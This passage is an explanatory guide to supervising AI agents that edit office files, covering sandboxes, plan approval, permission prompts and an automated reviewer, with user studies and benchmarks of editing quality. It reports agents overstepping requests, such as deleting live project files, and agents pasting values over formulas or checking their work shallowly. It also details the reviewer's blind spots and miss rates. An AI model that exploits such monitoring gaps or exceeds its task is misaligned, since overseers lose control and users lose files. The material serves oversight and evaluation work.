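| Plan approval | Work on the wrong task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | A wait, and a page to read |
| Permission prompts | Any step the user refuses | She approves a step without reading or understanding it | Frequent interruptions |
| Automated reviewer | Most steps that look destructive or go beyond the request | Some harmful steps get through, and so does wrong content | Extra processing and an occasional needless block |
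| No checks | Nothing | Anything the agent has the access to do | None until something goes wrong |

Giving an agent read-only access, a copy or a sandbox limits the damage it can do, even if nobody spots its mistake. This makes these measures the best protection against honest mistakes, which approval requests rarely catch. But a copy or sandbox has to be truly separate from the live files. In the September incident, the test copy contained links to the live project, so deleting the copy also deleted the originals.

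A sandbox protects only the files and systems that an agent cannot reach from inside it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that cannot reach the user's home or company network. Claude can still change files in any folder the user has connected, so the sandbox does not protect a contract stored there. If the user also lets Claude operate the screen, mouse and keyboard, it can change or delete files outside those folders. Anthropic suggests using a dedicated working folder. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises the university's users to connect only the folders a task needs and to stop a task that spreads beyond the request. Anthropic says sandboxes for coding agents take more upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability,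 and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Plan approval lets the user review the agent's plan before it edits anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits until the user approves it. She can rewrite the plan in a text editor first, then choose whether to approve each edit herself or leave the rest to the automated reviewer. The agent can still depart from the plan once work has started. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a stricter version in the older side panel of its browser extension, where the plan lists the websites Claude may use and Claude has to ask before visiting any others. The newer panel no longer shows a plan. For an annual report, a useful plan would list the files, sections and kinds of change, so that the user could delete an item such as "harmonise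 wording in sections 1–5" before the agent acted on it.

In theory, permission prompts give users the finest control, but many don't show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. It counted 80 cases in which users had let the agent run every action without asking them, and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall under both). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

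### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode, its automated reviewer, as a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and most other Claude apps are due to follow from late October. Enterprise customers of Claude Cowork generally still start in manual mode.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code sets out the order in which the harness handles each action:

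1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Reading files and editing files in the working folder go ahead without review, apart from a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. This includes most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files outside the folder and the starting of subagents.
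4. The reviewer's first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
5. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's actions and the user's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a table, and the agent tries to upload the whole report to an online converter. The reviewer sees the request and the attempted upload but not the agent's argument that the converter is harmless, so that argument can't influence its decision. Hidden instructions in a source file can't reach the reviewer directly either.

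Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, it has no way to check some actions. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. But when Anthropic showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic hid the user's messages, the reviewer missed fewer overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

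In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

After a block, the agent keeps working. It receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue without working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the agent is running unattended and nobody can answer a prompt, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the job, whereas in March the run would have stopped.

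Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I have reviewed this before you send it", the reviewer will block sending until the user lifts the condition. But the reviewer rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, and may lose it in a long session when the harness condenses earlier messages to free up space. A rule in the settings that denies the action is safer. Loosening a limit takes more precision because the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. One approval normally covers one action.

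The reviewer also checks work that an orchestrator passes to subagents. It checks the task description before a subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and the subagent's work and report once it finishes. If the final check finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a warning attached.

### Testers and the reviewer on the same commands

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode and human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the auto mode reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

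Anthropic gave the two totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6% (943 commands), so adding a typical tester to the reviewer would have made almost no difference. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through, perhaps because some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

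Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many, explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been people who click faster. More importantly, about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, which fewer prompts or more breaks would not have fixed. Many probably did not understand the command, or did not expect a prompt in a study to matter.

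Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of plans. A user who rejects a plan may only want one step changed, but people clearly do read plans. Someone with ten minutes for oversight will probably get more from reviewing one plan than from reviewing a hundred prompts.

By June, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or approval prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated reviewer, these users would realistically have no review at all.

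### How far the result carries

Anthropic designed the reviewer, commissioned the study and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The reviewer's advantage in this test is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but other features of the study limit what it shows about documents.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own files. Someone revising a contract she has to sign may read more carefully than a person paid to finish a coding task. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so a reviewer built to stop dangerous commands should do well on them. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the August results have to be read alongside the 0.4% rate of needless blocks from March, which came from a different set of actions.

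Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the job was, and a language model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

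Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, and he considers auto mode an improvement. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This approach is stronger where the job allows it, as most document jobs do. An agent renumbering a report, for example, needs very little access.

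*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a much higher error rate. On 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose scope or risk was not, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The requests were deliberately ambiguous and the test dates from April, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday work with the current version. But the reviewer checks each action against the user's request, so a vague request such as "tidy up the contracts folder" gives less protection than one that names the files.

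#### People outside software

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for office users. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

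Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had flagged and blocked 53.9% of the seven. The model had flagged all seven, so a person had approved any that went ahead in this group. Unlike auto mode, which blocks actions on its own, this system left the final decision to the user.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the actions were different. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Prompts can evidently work better than they do in coding tools if they are few and readable. They were still far from reliable, since 12 of the 34 people who were asked about every action agreed to the permanent deletion. The study was also limited,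 since one researcher ran it alone and participants spent about 11 minutes on it with nothing real to lose.

#### Fatigue in real work

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people reviewing code that agents had proposed for real projects. Across 400 repeat reviewers and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The study attributes the change to habit under a growing workload. Some of it could be justified trust, because although the typical size of the proposals stayed the same, size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these reviewers had a stake in the result, but their scrutiny still declined.

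*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks the user to approve more actions can be less safe, because the user's attention runs out. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions, five of them harmful. If the system asks about only 20 actions, including four of the harmful ones, the user is still attentive and catches 60% of those four, or 2.4 on average. If it asks about all 200, she tires and catches only 15% of the five, or 0.75 on average. Asking about every action can therefore be the wrong setting for a careful user.

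### Whether a model's approval is user control

An automated reviewer gives the user more control when it enforces limits she has set, such as a rule that no file may leave the company. It applies those limits more consistently than she could.

For most approvals in auto mode, the user never sees the action, and the reviewer allows it because nothing in it looks dangerous or beyond the request. This kind of reviewer makes the agent more reliable, as a better model would, but its approval gives the agent no information about what the user wants. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The feature is meant to reduce interruptions, but this also gives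 the user fewer chances to notice that the work is going in the wrong direction.

A user who switches to a reviewer gives up a good deal of control if she has been reading the prompts, but little if she has been clicking through them unread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it is poor evidence that someone wants the system to make the same choice for her in future. Feeling in control is not good evidence of real control either, since Yan's participants reported high control under every design, including the one that blocked the least.

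Anthropic tells users of Claude Cowork that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including files it changes and messages it sends. A user who hands over approvals is still responsible, and should therefore approve a plan and set firm limits at the start, and keep a way to undo the work afterwards.

### Edits the reviewer never sees

Auto mode protects documents much less than you would expect from its error rates, because in Claude Code nearly all edits to files in the working folder skip the reviewer. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that records every change to a project. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits of this kind. When an agent edits a report, nearly all such actions could be.

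Sending those edits to the reviewer would not solve the problem, because the reviewer never receives the contents of files the agent has read. If an agent writes "4.9 million" in a report where the spreadsheet has 4.6 million, the reviewer would receive the edit and the user's request but not the spreadsheet, so it could not tell that the number is wrong. Auto mode can stop an agent from uploading the report or wiping the folder, but finding a wrong figure requires comparing it with the source.

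The document apps differ, though none of them closes this gap:

- Claude Cowork has a manual mode, an auto mode and a mode that skips approvals. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists connectors (links to services such as email), plugins, browsers and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites" as covered by auto mode. The list does not name edits to files in connected folders, so users shouldn't count on a review of those. Claude asks before permanently deleting a file, except when it is operating the computer through the screen. Overwriting a paragraph is not a deletion in this sense.
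- Claude for Word and Claude for Excel ask for confirmation before a risky operation, and the Excel add-in also warns before it overwrites existing data. Anthropic's guide to the Excel add-in recommends starting from a trusted copy before any wide-ranging edit. The guides to the two add-ins describe no automated reviewer.
- Copilot in Excel changes the workbook directly. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning off autosave to experiment without saving the results, and restoring an earlier version if something goes wrong. Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* notes that a sidebar lists each step as Copilot completes it. This lets the user follow the work, but by the time she reads a step, Copilot may have finished it.

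Some spreadsheet agents ask for approval specifically before risky changes. Coherent, a software company, offers a mode that asks before its agent clears cells, changes formatting or deletes sheets, and recommends it as a good default for editing workbooks. It tells users to reject or skip any prompt they find unclear, which is sensible advice for every product. On a large workbook, though, this mode could still produce enough prompts to cause approval fatigue. For a long edit, tracked changes are usually better, because the user can review the revisions together once the agent has finished.

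### Backups and actions that cannot be undone

Most wrong edits to a document are reversible if an earlier version survives. Word's undo command is the quickest remedy, but it steps back through changes in order, so removing an early mistake also removes the good edits made after it, and closing the file normally clears the list. For anything that would take more than an hour to recreate, a user can prepare as follows:

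1. Save the starting version somewhere the agent cannot write. This could be a drive that she then unplugs, or an account to which the agent has no access. A second folder on the same laptop is not enough if the agent can reach it. In the September incident, the project's version history sat inside the project and went with it.
2. Turn on the cloud service's version history as well, and check how long it keeps old versions. This is what saved the law professor's notes. It protects the file only if the agent cannot delete the versions, so she should not leave the agent in a browser that is signed in to the storage account with full rights.
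3. Test the backup before the job starts. She should restore the file to a new folder, open it in Word or Excel, and look at the comments, formulas and images. A test like this also shows how long a recovery takes.
4. Save a named version after each stage of the work, such as "figures updated" or "summary rewritten". If an error turns up later, she can go back one stage instead of starting again.
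5. Write down what the backup can't reverse, and decide in advance whether the agent may do any of it.

| Action | What a backup can recover |
|---|---|
| Rewriting or deleting a passage | The old passage |
| Accepting all tracked changes | The file with its revisions, from a version saved beforehand |
| Overwriting a shared file | The earlier version, though restoring it may discard colleagues' later edits |
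| Permanently deleting a file | The file, if the backup was out of the agent's reach |
| Emailing a draft or sharing a link | Nothing, once somebody has read or copied it |
| Uploading a file to an outside service | Nothing on the other company's servers |
| Submitting a form, signing or paying | Nothing, unless the other side agrees to cancel |

For the last three rows, blocking an action is usually better than asking the user to approve it. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote its own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two times out of three, and the group blocked only about 40% of those actions overall. For private information, "never" would have stopped every unwanted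 action without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it.

Claude Cowork users can make the same choice for each connector tool, setting it to "Blocked", or to "Always ask" if the job may need it. An agent updating six figures in a report doesn't need to send email, for example, so the user can block the email tool without affecting the job.

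## Changing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without damage

A backup helps only if the user notices that an edit went wrong, and a bad edit to an Office file can look right. An agent can reproduce a page's appearance while replacing its native structure, such as a list, formula or table. The user may not notice the damage until someone next changes the file.

### Edits that only look right

Suppose a contract has seven numbered clauses, and an agent adds an eighth by typing "8." in front of it instead of extending Word's list. The page looks fine. When a lawyer later inserts a new clause 5, Word renumbers the real list items but leaves the typed number alone, so the contract has two clauses numbered 8. Similarly, a heading that is only large bold text will be missing from an automatic table of contents.

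In Excel, the equivalent fault is a fixed number where a formula belongs. A total calculated with =SUM(B2:B13) updates when someone corrects the March figure, but if an agent has pasted in 4,612,380 instead, the total stays the same, and so does every percentage and chart that depends on it. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found in *MBABench* that Claude's web app had done this in a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, calculating the results outside Excel and pasting them in. The results were correct, so comparing values would not have revealed the problem, but nobody could trace or update them. In another workbook, a formula for a twelve-month total covered the wrong quarters but still gave the expected answer because the quarterly figures were so similar.

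In PowerPoint, an agent may cover a table with text boxes that look like its cells. If the user moves the table, the boxes stay behind and the old figures reappear. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejects such patches by checking that the slide contains a real table with the right contents.

Comparing images of the pages often misses such faults. For *WordEval*, three people opened 258 edited documents in Word and rejected 91 by majority vote. Park and colleagues then compared images of the same documents with images of the correct versions, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Forty-one of the 91 bad documents passed when the pass mark was 0.99. Raising it to 0.999 let only seven through but also failed more than a quarter of the good documents.

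### How well agents edit Word documents

*WordEval*, from November 2026, has 642 cases. Of these, 546 require a single edit and together cover 231 Word commands, from bold text to charts and diagrams. The other 96 combine several edits in one document.

For each case, a program builds a small document containing only what the edit requires, then makes the edit in Word to produce the correct version. The agent receives the original document and a written instruction. A checker then opens the agent's file in Word and reads the properties of its objects. It checks that the requested change was made and that other features, such as the surrounding text, the number of paragraphs or the size of a table, were preserved. The case fails if any check fails. The preservation checks cover only what the edit might plausibly disturb, so a pass does not prove that the rest of the document is identical.

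| System | Single edits | Combined edits | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| People using Word (average of three) | 85.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| ZCode, GLM-5.2 | 58.2% | 39.6% | 55.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.9% | 40.6% | 52.8% |
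| Qwen Code, Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| Mini Agent, MiniMax M3 | 47.3% | 29.2% | 44.5% |

Opus 5 passed more cases than the average of the three people but slightly fewer than the best of them, who passed 88.3%. This comparison is weak evidence about everyday editing, because the cases cover as many commands as possible regardless of how often people use them. They include commands that someone who edits contracts all day may never have used, such as adding a bevel to a picture.

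The eight agents did best on tables (83.2% on average) and paragraphs (81.1%). They did worst on pictures (44.9%), SmartArt diagrams (50.7%) and page structure (53.8%). Page structure includes headers and footers, so renumbering the pages of an annual report is riskier than it sounds. Some failures came from the harness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was limited to 50 steps and ten minutes per case, returned no document in 41.7% of cases.

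The checker was slightly too strict. It failed 28 of the 167 documents that the human judges had accepted and passed 5 of the 91 they had rejected, so the true success rates are probably somewhat higher than the scores.

### Opus 5's mistakes

Opus 5 failed 83 cases. In 24 of them it produced no document, and in the other 59 it produced a valid document with something wrong in it. Park and colleagues sorted those 59 by hand.

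| Fault | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right object, wrong setting | 23 | 39.0% |
| Wrong underlying structure | 20 | 33.9% |
| Missing element | 7 | 11.9% |
| Change in the wrong place | 4 | 6.8% |
| Wrong content | 4 | 6.8% |
| Change nobody requested | 1 | 1.7% |

Nearly three quarters of the faults were therefore wrong settings or wrong structure, which a reader could easily miss. In one case the agent chose the wrong numbering format for footnotes. In several others it added a picture effect that Word reported as present, but the saved file lacked an image layer that Word normally stores with the effect. Some faults would do little harm, such as an invisible character the agent inserted into "sin x", which did not change how the equation looked.

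Only five of the documents had a misplaced or unrequested change. This is encouraging, but the test documents were small and contained little else to damage. A sixty-page report has far more comments, fields and images that an edit could disturb.

### Why combined edits fail more often

All eight systems did worse on combined edits, by 3 to 19 percentage points, and the people did worse by 16. Much of this drop is expected because every extra edit is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each edit right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it will get two edits right 90% of the time but ten edits right only 60% of the time. Opus 5's results are close to this. It passed 88.7% of the cases with two edits and 66.7% of those with seven or more, though there were only six of these larger cases, averaging about ten edits each. Its reliability on each edit hardly changed with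 the number of edits in a request. Edits that it could do separately also succeeded 91–97% of the time when combined with others.

Edits can also interfere with each other. For example, if an agent fails to insert a chart, it can't then label the chart's columns. Layout caused the most trouble, because moving or rotating one object can affect the position of another. Across all eight systems, edits that had worked separately failed 28.1% of the time in requests where they interacted through the layout, compared with 8.8% where they did not affect one another. The failure rate was 4.8% where one edit changed what a later edit applied to, such as adding a row before splitting a table.

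When a request combines several kinds of edit, it makes sense to finish the text and tables before positioning pictures and shapes, because added text can push them out of place.

### Longer jobs and linked workbooks

DocOps, from July 2026, tests longer jobs in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Its 210 tasks have four levels: 50 require one edit, 40 combine a few edits in one file, 60 require a whole workflow in one file, and 60 draw on several files. As in *WordEval*, the researchers created the documents, but they based the tasks on requests and workflows they had collected.

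A program inspects each finished file. In one Excel task, the agent has to total the maintenance costs. The cell must contain a formula that adds up the matching rows and produces 9,125, so an agent that just types the number fails. A specialist reviewed 128 of the program's verdicts and agreed with 122.

GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best result, 67.1%, with added skills, which are written instructions for handling each type of file. Results fell steeply as the jobs got longer. Averaged over the harnesses it ran in, GPT-5.5 completed 72.5% of single edits but only 23.7% of tasks that used several files.

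Averaged across all the models and harnesses, the drop was largest in Excel, which was the easiest format for single edits and the hardest for whole workflows. Excel's success rate was 43.3% on tasks that combined a few edits and 5.8% on workflows. The workflow success rate was 23.3% in PDF, 20.3% in Word and 12.9% in PowerPoint. The ranking of formats is more informative than the percentages, because the averages include many small models and a leading agent should do considerably better than 5.8% on Excel workflows.

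Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the links between cells. In a workbook, a monthly sheet may add up a list of orders, a summary may calculate growth from the monthly totals, and a chart may plot the summary. An agent that sorts the orders incorrectly can make the totals, the growth figures and the chart wrong while editing only one sheet. In a PDF, by contrast, moving page 6 does not change the words on page 9.

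The researchers describe three common types of failure. In one, the agent loses track of the document's state. It makes each change correctly but forgets how the changes fit together. For example, it might move the pages of a PDF and leave an outdated page in the final file. A list of the intended final order of pages or sheets lets both the agent and the user check the result.

The most common failure was shallow checking, in which the agent rereads its work, sees plausible content and stops. In a spreadsheet, it may confirm that every total has a number without checking whether the number comes from the right formula. The user can ask for the missing check: "Confirm that every cell in column I contains a formula, and list the range each one adds up."

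The third type is destructive editing, where the agent makes the requested change but damages the file's native structure. It might turn headings into ordinary text, remove the rules that limit what people can enter in a cell, or patch a PowerPoint table so that it only looks updated.

### Different ways to edit a file

The same model can do much better or worse depending on how it edits the file.

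| Editing route | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed document tools | The agent can make only the kinds of change the tools allow | No tool fits the job |
| A script outside Office | Fast and consistent for repeated changes | The script fails to update references, or drops features it doesn't support |
| The file's XML | Access to everything in the file | Broken links between the file's parts |
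| A macro or add-in | The Office program handles references and layout | One faulty command can change many cells |
| The program's own menus | Every feature a person can use | Slow, and the agent may click the wrong thing |

In DocOps, GPT-5.5 completed 13.8% of tasks with fixed document tools, 52.4% with a general command line and 64.8% in Codex without added skills. Codex could write scripts, inspect the results and try again. However, the fixed-tool agent had a small step limit, while the command-line agent had up to 200 turns. Some of the gap may come from agents running out of steps, so the result doesn't show that restricted tools are a bad idea in general. Adding skills made little difference, raising GPT-5.5's score in Codex by 2.4 points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in Claude Code by 3.3.

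*Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for agents to edit real Excel workbooks, including files from the collapsed energy company Enron. The researchers removed formulas, charts, pivot tables (summary tables that Excel builds from data) or conditional formatting from finished workbooks and asked agents to recreate what was missing. Agents used openpyxl, a Python library that edits workbooks without Excel; Office.js, the interface for Office add-ins; or VBA, Excel's macro language. The table gives the stricter of the study's two scores for four of the six models.

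| Model | openpyxl | Office.js | VBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 19.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 22.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 22.8% |

All six models did best with VBA. Agents using openpyxl struggled especially with charts and pivot tables, and almost no agent could recreate a pivot table with any method. The scores are low partly because the requests were very short, such as asking for a scatter chart without naming the cells, so the agents had to guess many details. Office.js was no better than openpyxl for the two GPT models shown here, so access to Excel's own features does not guarantee a better result. The models may have done better with VBA simply because they saw more VBA code in training.

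Scripts that edit spreadsheets outside Excel often fail because they have to do things that Excel normally does. When a person inserts a row in Excel, it adjusts the formulas that refer to the cells below. A script using openpyxl has to find and rewrite those formulas itself. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) reports that models often copy a formula down a column without adjusting its references correctly, or confuse clearing cells with deleting rows. Clearing row 12 leaves it empty, while deleting it moves everything below up by one and may cause formulas that pointed to cells in that row to show #REF!, Excel's error for a missing reference. *Spreadsheet-RL* therefore gives agents special tools for common spreadsheet operations and keeps general code for everything else.

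A script can also destroy formulas by accident. openpyxl loads either the formulas in a workbook or the results that Excel last saved. If a script loads the results and then saves the file, every formula becomes a fixed value. The workbook looks the same, and the script reports no error. *SheetAlign* (2026) also points out that a program can run successfully and still change cells it should have left alone.

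Editing the XML directly is risky because the parts of an Office file refer to each other by number. In many workbooks, a cell that displays "Europe" contains only the number of an entry in a shared list of text. If an agent adds an entry in the middle of that list without updating the cells, every later entry moves down by one, and labels throughout the workbook change. Excel may open the file without showing an error. Other mistakes, such as deleting an image but not the reference to it, can leave a gap in the page or make the program offer to repair the file. Direct XML editing is sometimes the only way to reach an unusual feature, but for a routine change it is safer to ask for a method that lets the Office program manage these references.

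An agent can also operate the program through its menus, as a person would. *PPT-Eval* (2026) tests this with 120 tasks on openly licensed slide decks in PowerPoint Online. Agents have access to every feature, including animations, but often complete only part of a task.

### Tests on real business material

The largest recent test of business spreadsheets is *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026). Financial experts built workbooks from company reports and filings, then removed sections or introduced errors for agents to fix. Each of the 321 tasks involves, on average, nearly 12 sheets and requires changing 594 cells. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, got every cell right in 34.9% of tasks.

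| Claude Opus 4.6 | Required cells correct | Whole workbook correct |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in simple templates | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing financial models | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.4% | 12.0% |

If a workbook needs 1,000 new values and an agent gets 90% of them right, 100 are wrong. The user can't easily tell which ones, and other cells may depend on them.

Agents most often failed because they looked at too little of the workbook or chose the wrong cells. In one banking model, Opus 4.6 used textbook formulas instead of following the ones already in the workbook. Its formulas were sound but pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the required cells were correct. Telling the agent which neighbouring formula to use as a pattern would reduce this risk.

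*SpreadsheetBench 2* is much harder than updating six figures, especially when the agent has to find errors that nobody has described. But its scoring compares cell values, so an agent could pass by pasting a correct number over a formula. Of four commercial products tested on 30 difficult examples, Claude for Excel scored highest, with 15.4%, but 30 examples are too few to rank the products reliably. The main results come from models released before the summer of 2026, so current models may do better.

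Newer agents still have trouble building workbooks from scratch. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) set 101 financial modelling tasks in October, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The best of more than 20 agents passed 16%. To pass, a workbook had to give the right answers and be easy to read, check and change. For example, models with a timeline had to use a single labelled date to control every period, so that postponing a deal means changing one cell. This pass rate doesn't apply to small edits, but the single-date requirement is useful for them too, because an agent that changes one cell has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that updates a date in 200 places.

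*EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) tested agents on 183 editing tasks in 28 real slide decks, including lectures, research talks and proposals. Each task affected nine slides on average. The researchers marked which objects on those slides had to change, which could change and which had to stay the same. An edit could therefore fail because it damaged something else on the slide, or on another slide, even if the agent had done what the user asked.

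One paper compared Claude Code, which edited the XML, with the researchers' own system, EditPPT, which first identifies the objects to change and then edits them through PowerPoint with 37 tools. When both used Sonnet 5, Claude Code completed 73.8% of tasks and EditPPT 74.3%. But Claude Code damaged something else on about one in 16 of the slides where it had found the right object, compared with one in 42 for EditPPT. EditPPT took three times as long and cost more than twice as much. With a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, Claude Code completed only 53.6% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for EditPPT.

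These results suggest that restricted tools can work well if they can do everything the job requires and the agent has time to use them. The two systems also differed in their instructions and other features, so the tools may not fully explain the difference in results. Both systems still had difficulty with decks of more than 30 slides, where Claude Code completed 56.2% of tasks and EditPPT completed 66.7%, again with Sonnet 5.

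An ordinary text edit, such as translating a sentence, can break an equation in the same text box. EditPPT reads equations separately and changes only the text around them. After an edit, it also compares each slide with its previous state and tries again if it finds a missed target or unwanted change. If the edited object itself is wrong, it restores the earlier state before retrying. In the 57 tasks where this check led to another attempt, the share of undamaged slides rose from 93.0% to 97.7%.

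### A procedure for one linked workbook

Suppose a sales workbook has a sheet of orders, a sheet that totals them by month, a summary with growth rates, and a chart. The user wants an agent to add a new region. The change affects every sheet, so she should give the agent more guidance than she would for replacing one figure.

1. **List the dependencies.** Before any editing, she asks the agent to list every formula, chart, pivot table, drop-down list and named range (a label for a block of cells) that uses the existing regions. The list should include hidden sheets and links to other workbooks. She can check a few entries with Excel's Trace Dependents command, which draws arrows from a cell to the formulas that use it. If the list leaves out a formula she knows about, the agent is not ready to edit.

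2. **Make a copy and record the starting values.** She notes the main totals, the number of rows in each sheet and any errors that are already there. If the workbook takes data from other files, she checks that the copy still reads the right ones. She also keeps the agent's access to those files read-only.

3. **Edit the copy within clear limits.** *DUET* (2026), which develops an agent together with its grader, contains useful rules for this. The agent should change only the intended cells, keep formulas as formulas when it moves or sorts data, and remove any temporary cells it created. The user can add that new rows should follow the formulas and formatting of an existing region. If possible, the agent should insert them through Excel, which will update most references, and then check that every total includes the new rows.

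4. **Recalculate everything.** A script may save new formulas without calculating them, so the results can be missing or out of date until Excel opens the file. In Excel for Windows, Ctrl+Alt+F9 recalculates all formulas in the open workbooks. Pivot tables usually need a separate refresh. She then searches for errors such as #REF! and compares them with the ones she noted at the start.

5. **Test what should be unchanged.** The totals for the old regions should match the values she recorded. If the new region has no orders yet, the overall total should match too. She also checks that cells which had formulas still have them, because a pasted number would pass the comparison of totals. A quick test is to add 1,000 to one order and see whether the monthly total, the summary and the chart all change as expected. She does this for one order in the new region and one in an old region, and then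 restores the original values.

6. **Reopen the file in Excel.** She saves and closes the copy, then opens it again in the desktop program instead of relying on a preview. If Excel offers to repair it, she should go back to the previous version, because a repair can remove content. Otherwise she tries the filters and drop-down lists, looks at the chart, and checks the print preview. She replaces the original only when all of these work, and keeps the old version in case a colleague later finds a problem in a sheet she did not test.

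## Dividing and combining work among agents

When several agents share a job, the result can be wrong even if each does its part well, because errors also arise when work passes from one agent to another. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator for a short annual report, and the job is worth dividing. The orchestrator assigns the sales, costs and outlook sections to three writing agents, adds a summary, joins the four parts and passes the report to a checker.

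### Five weak points in one report

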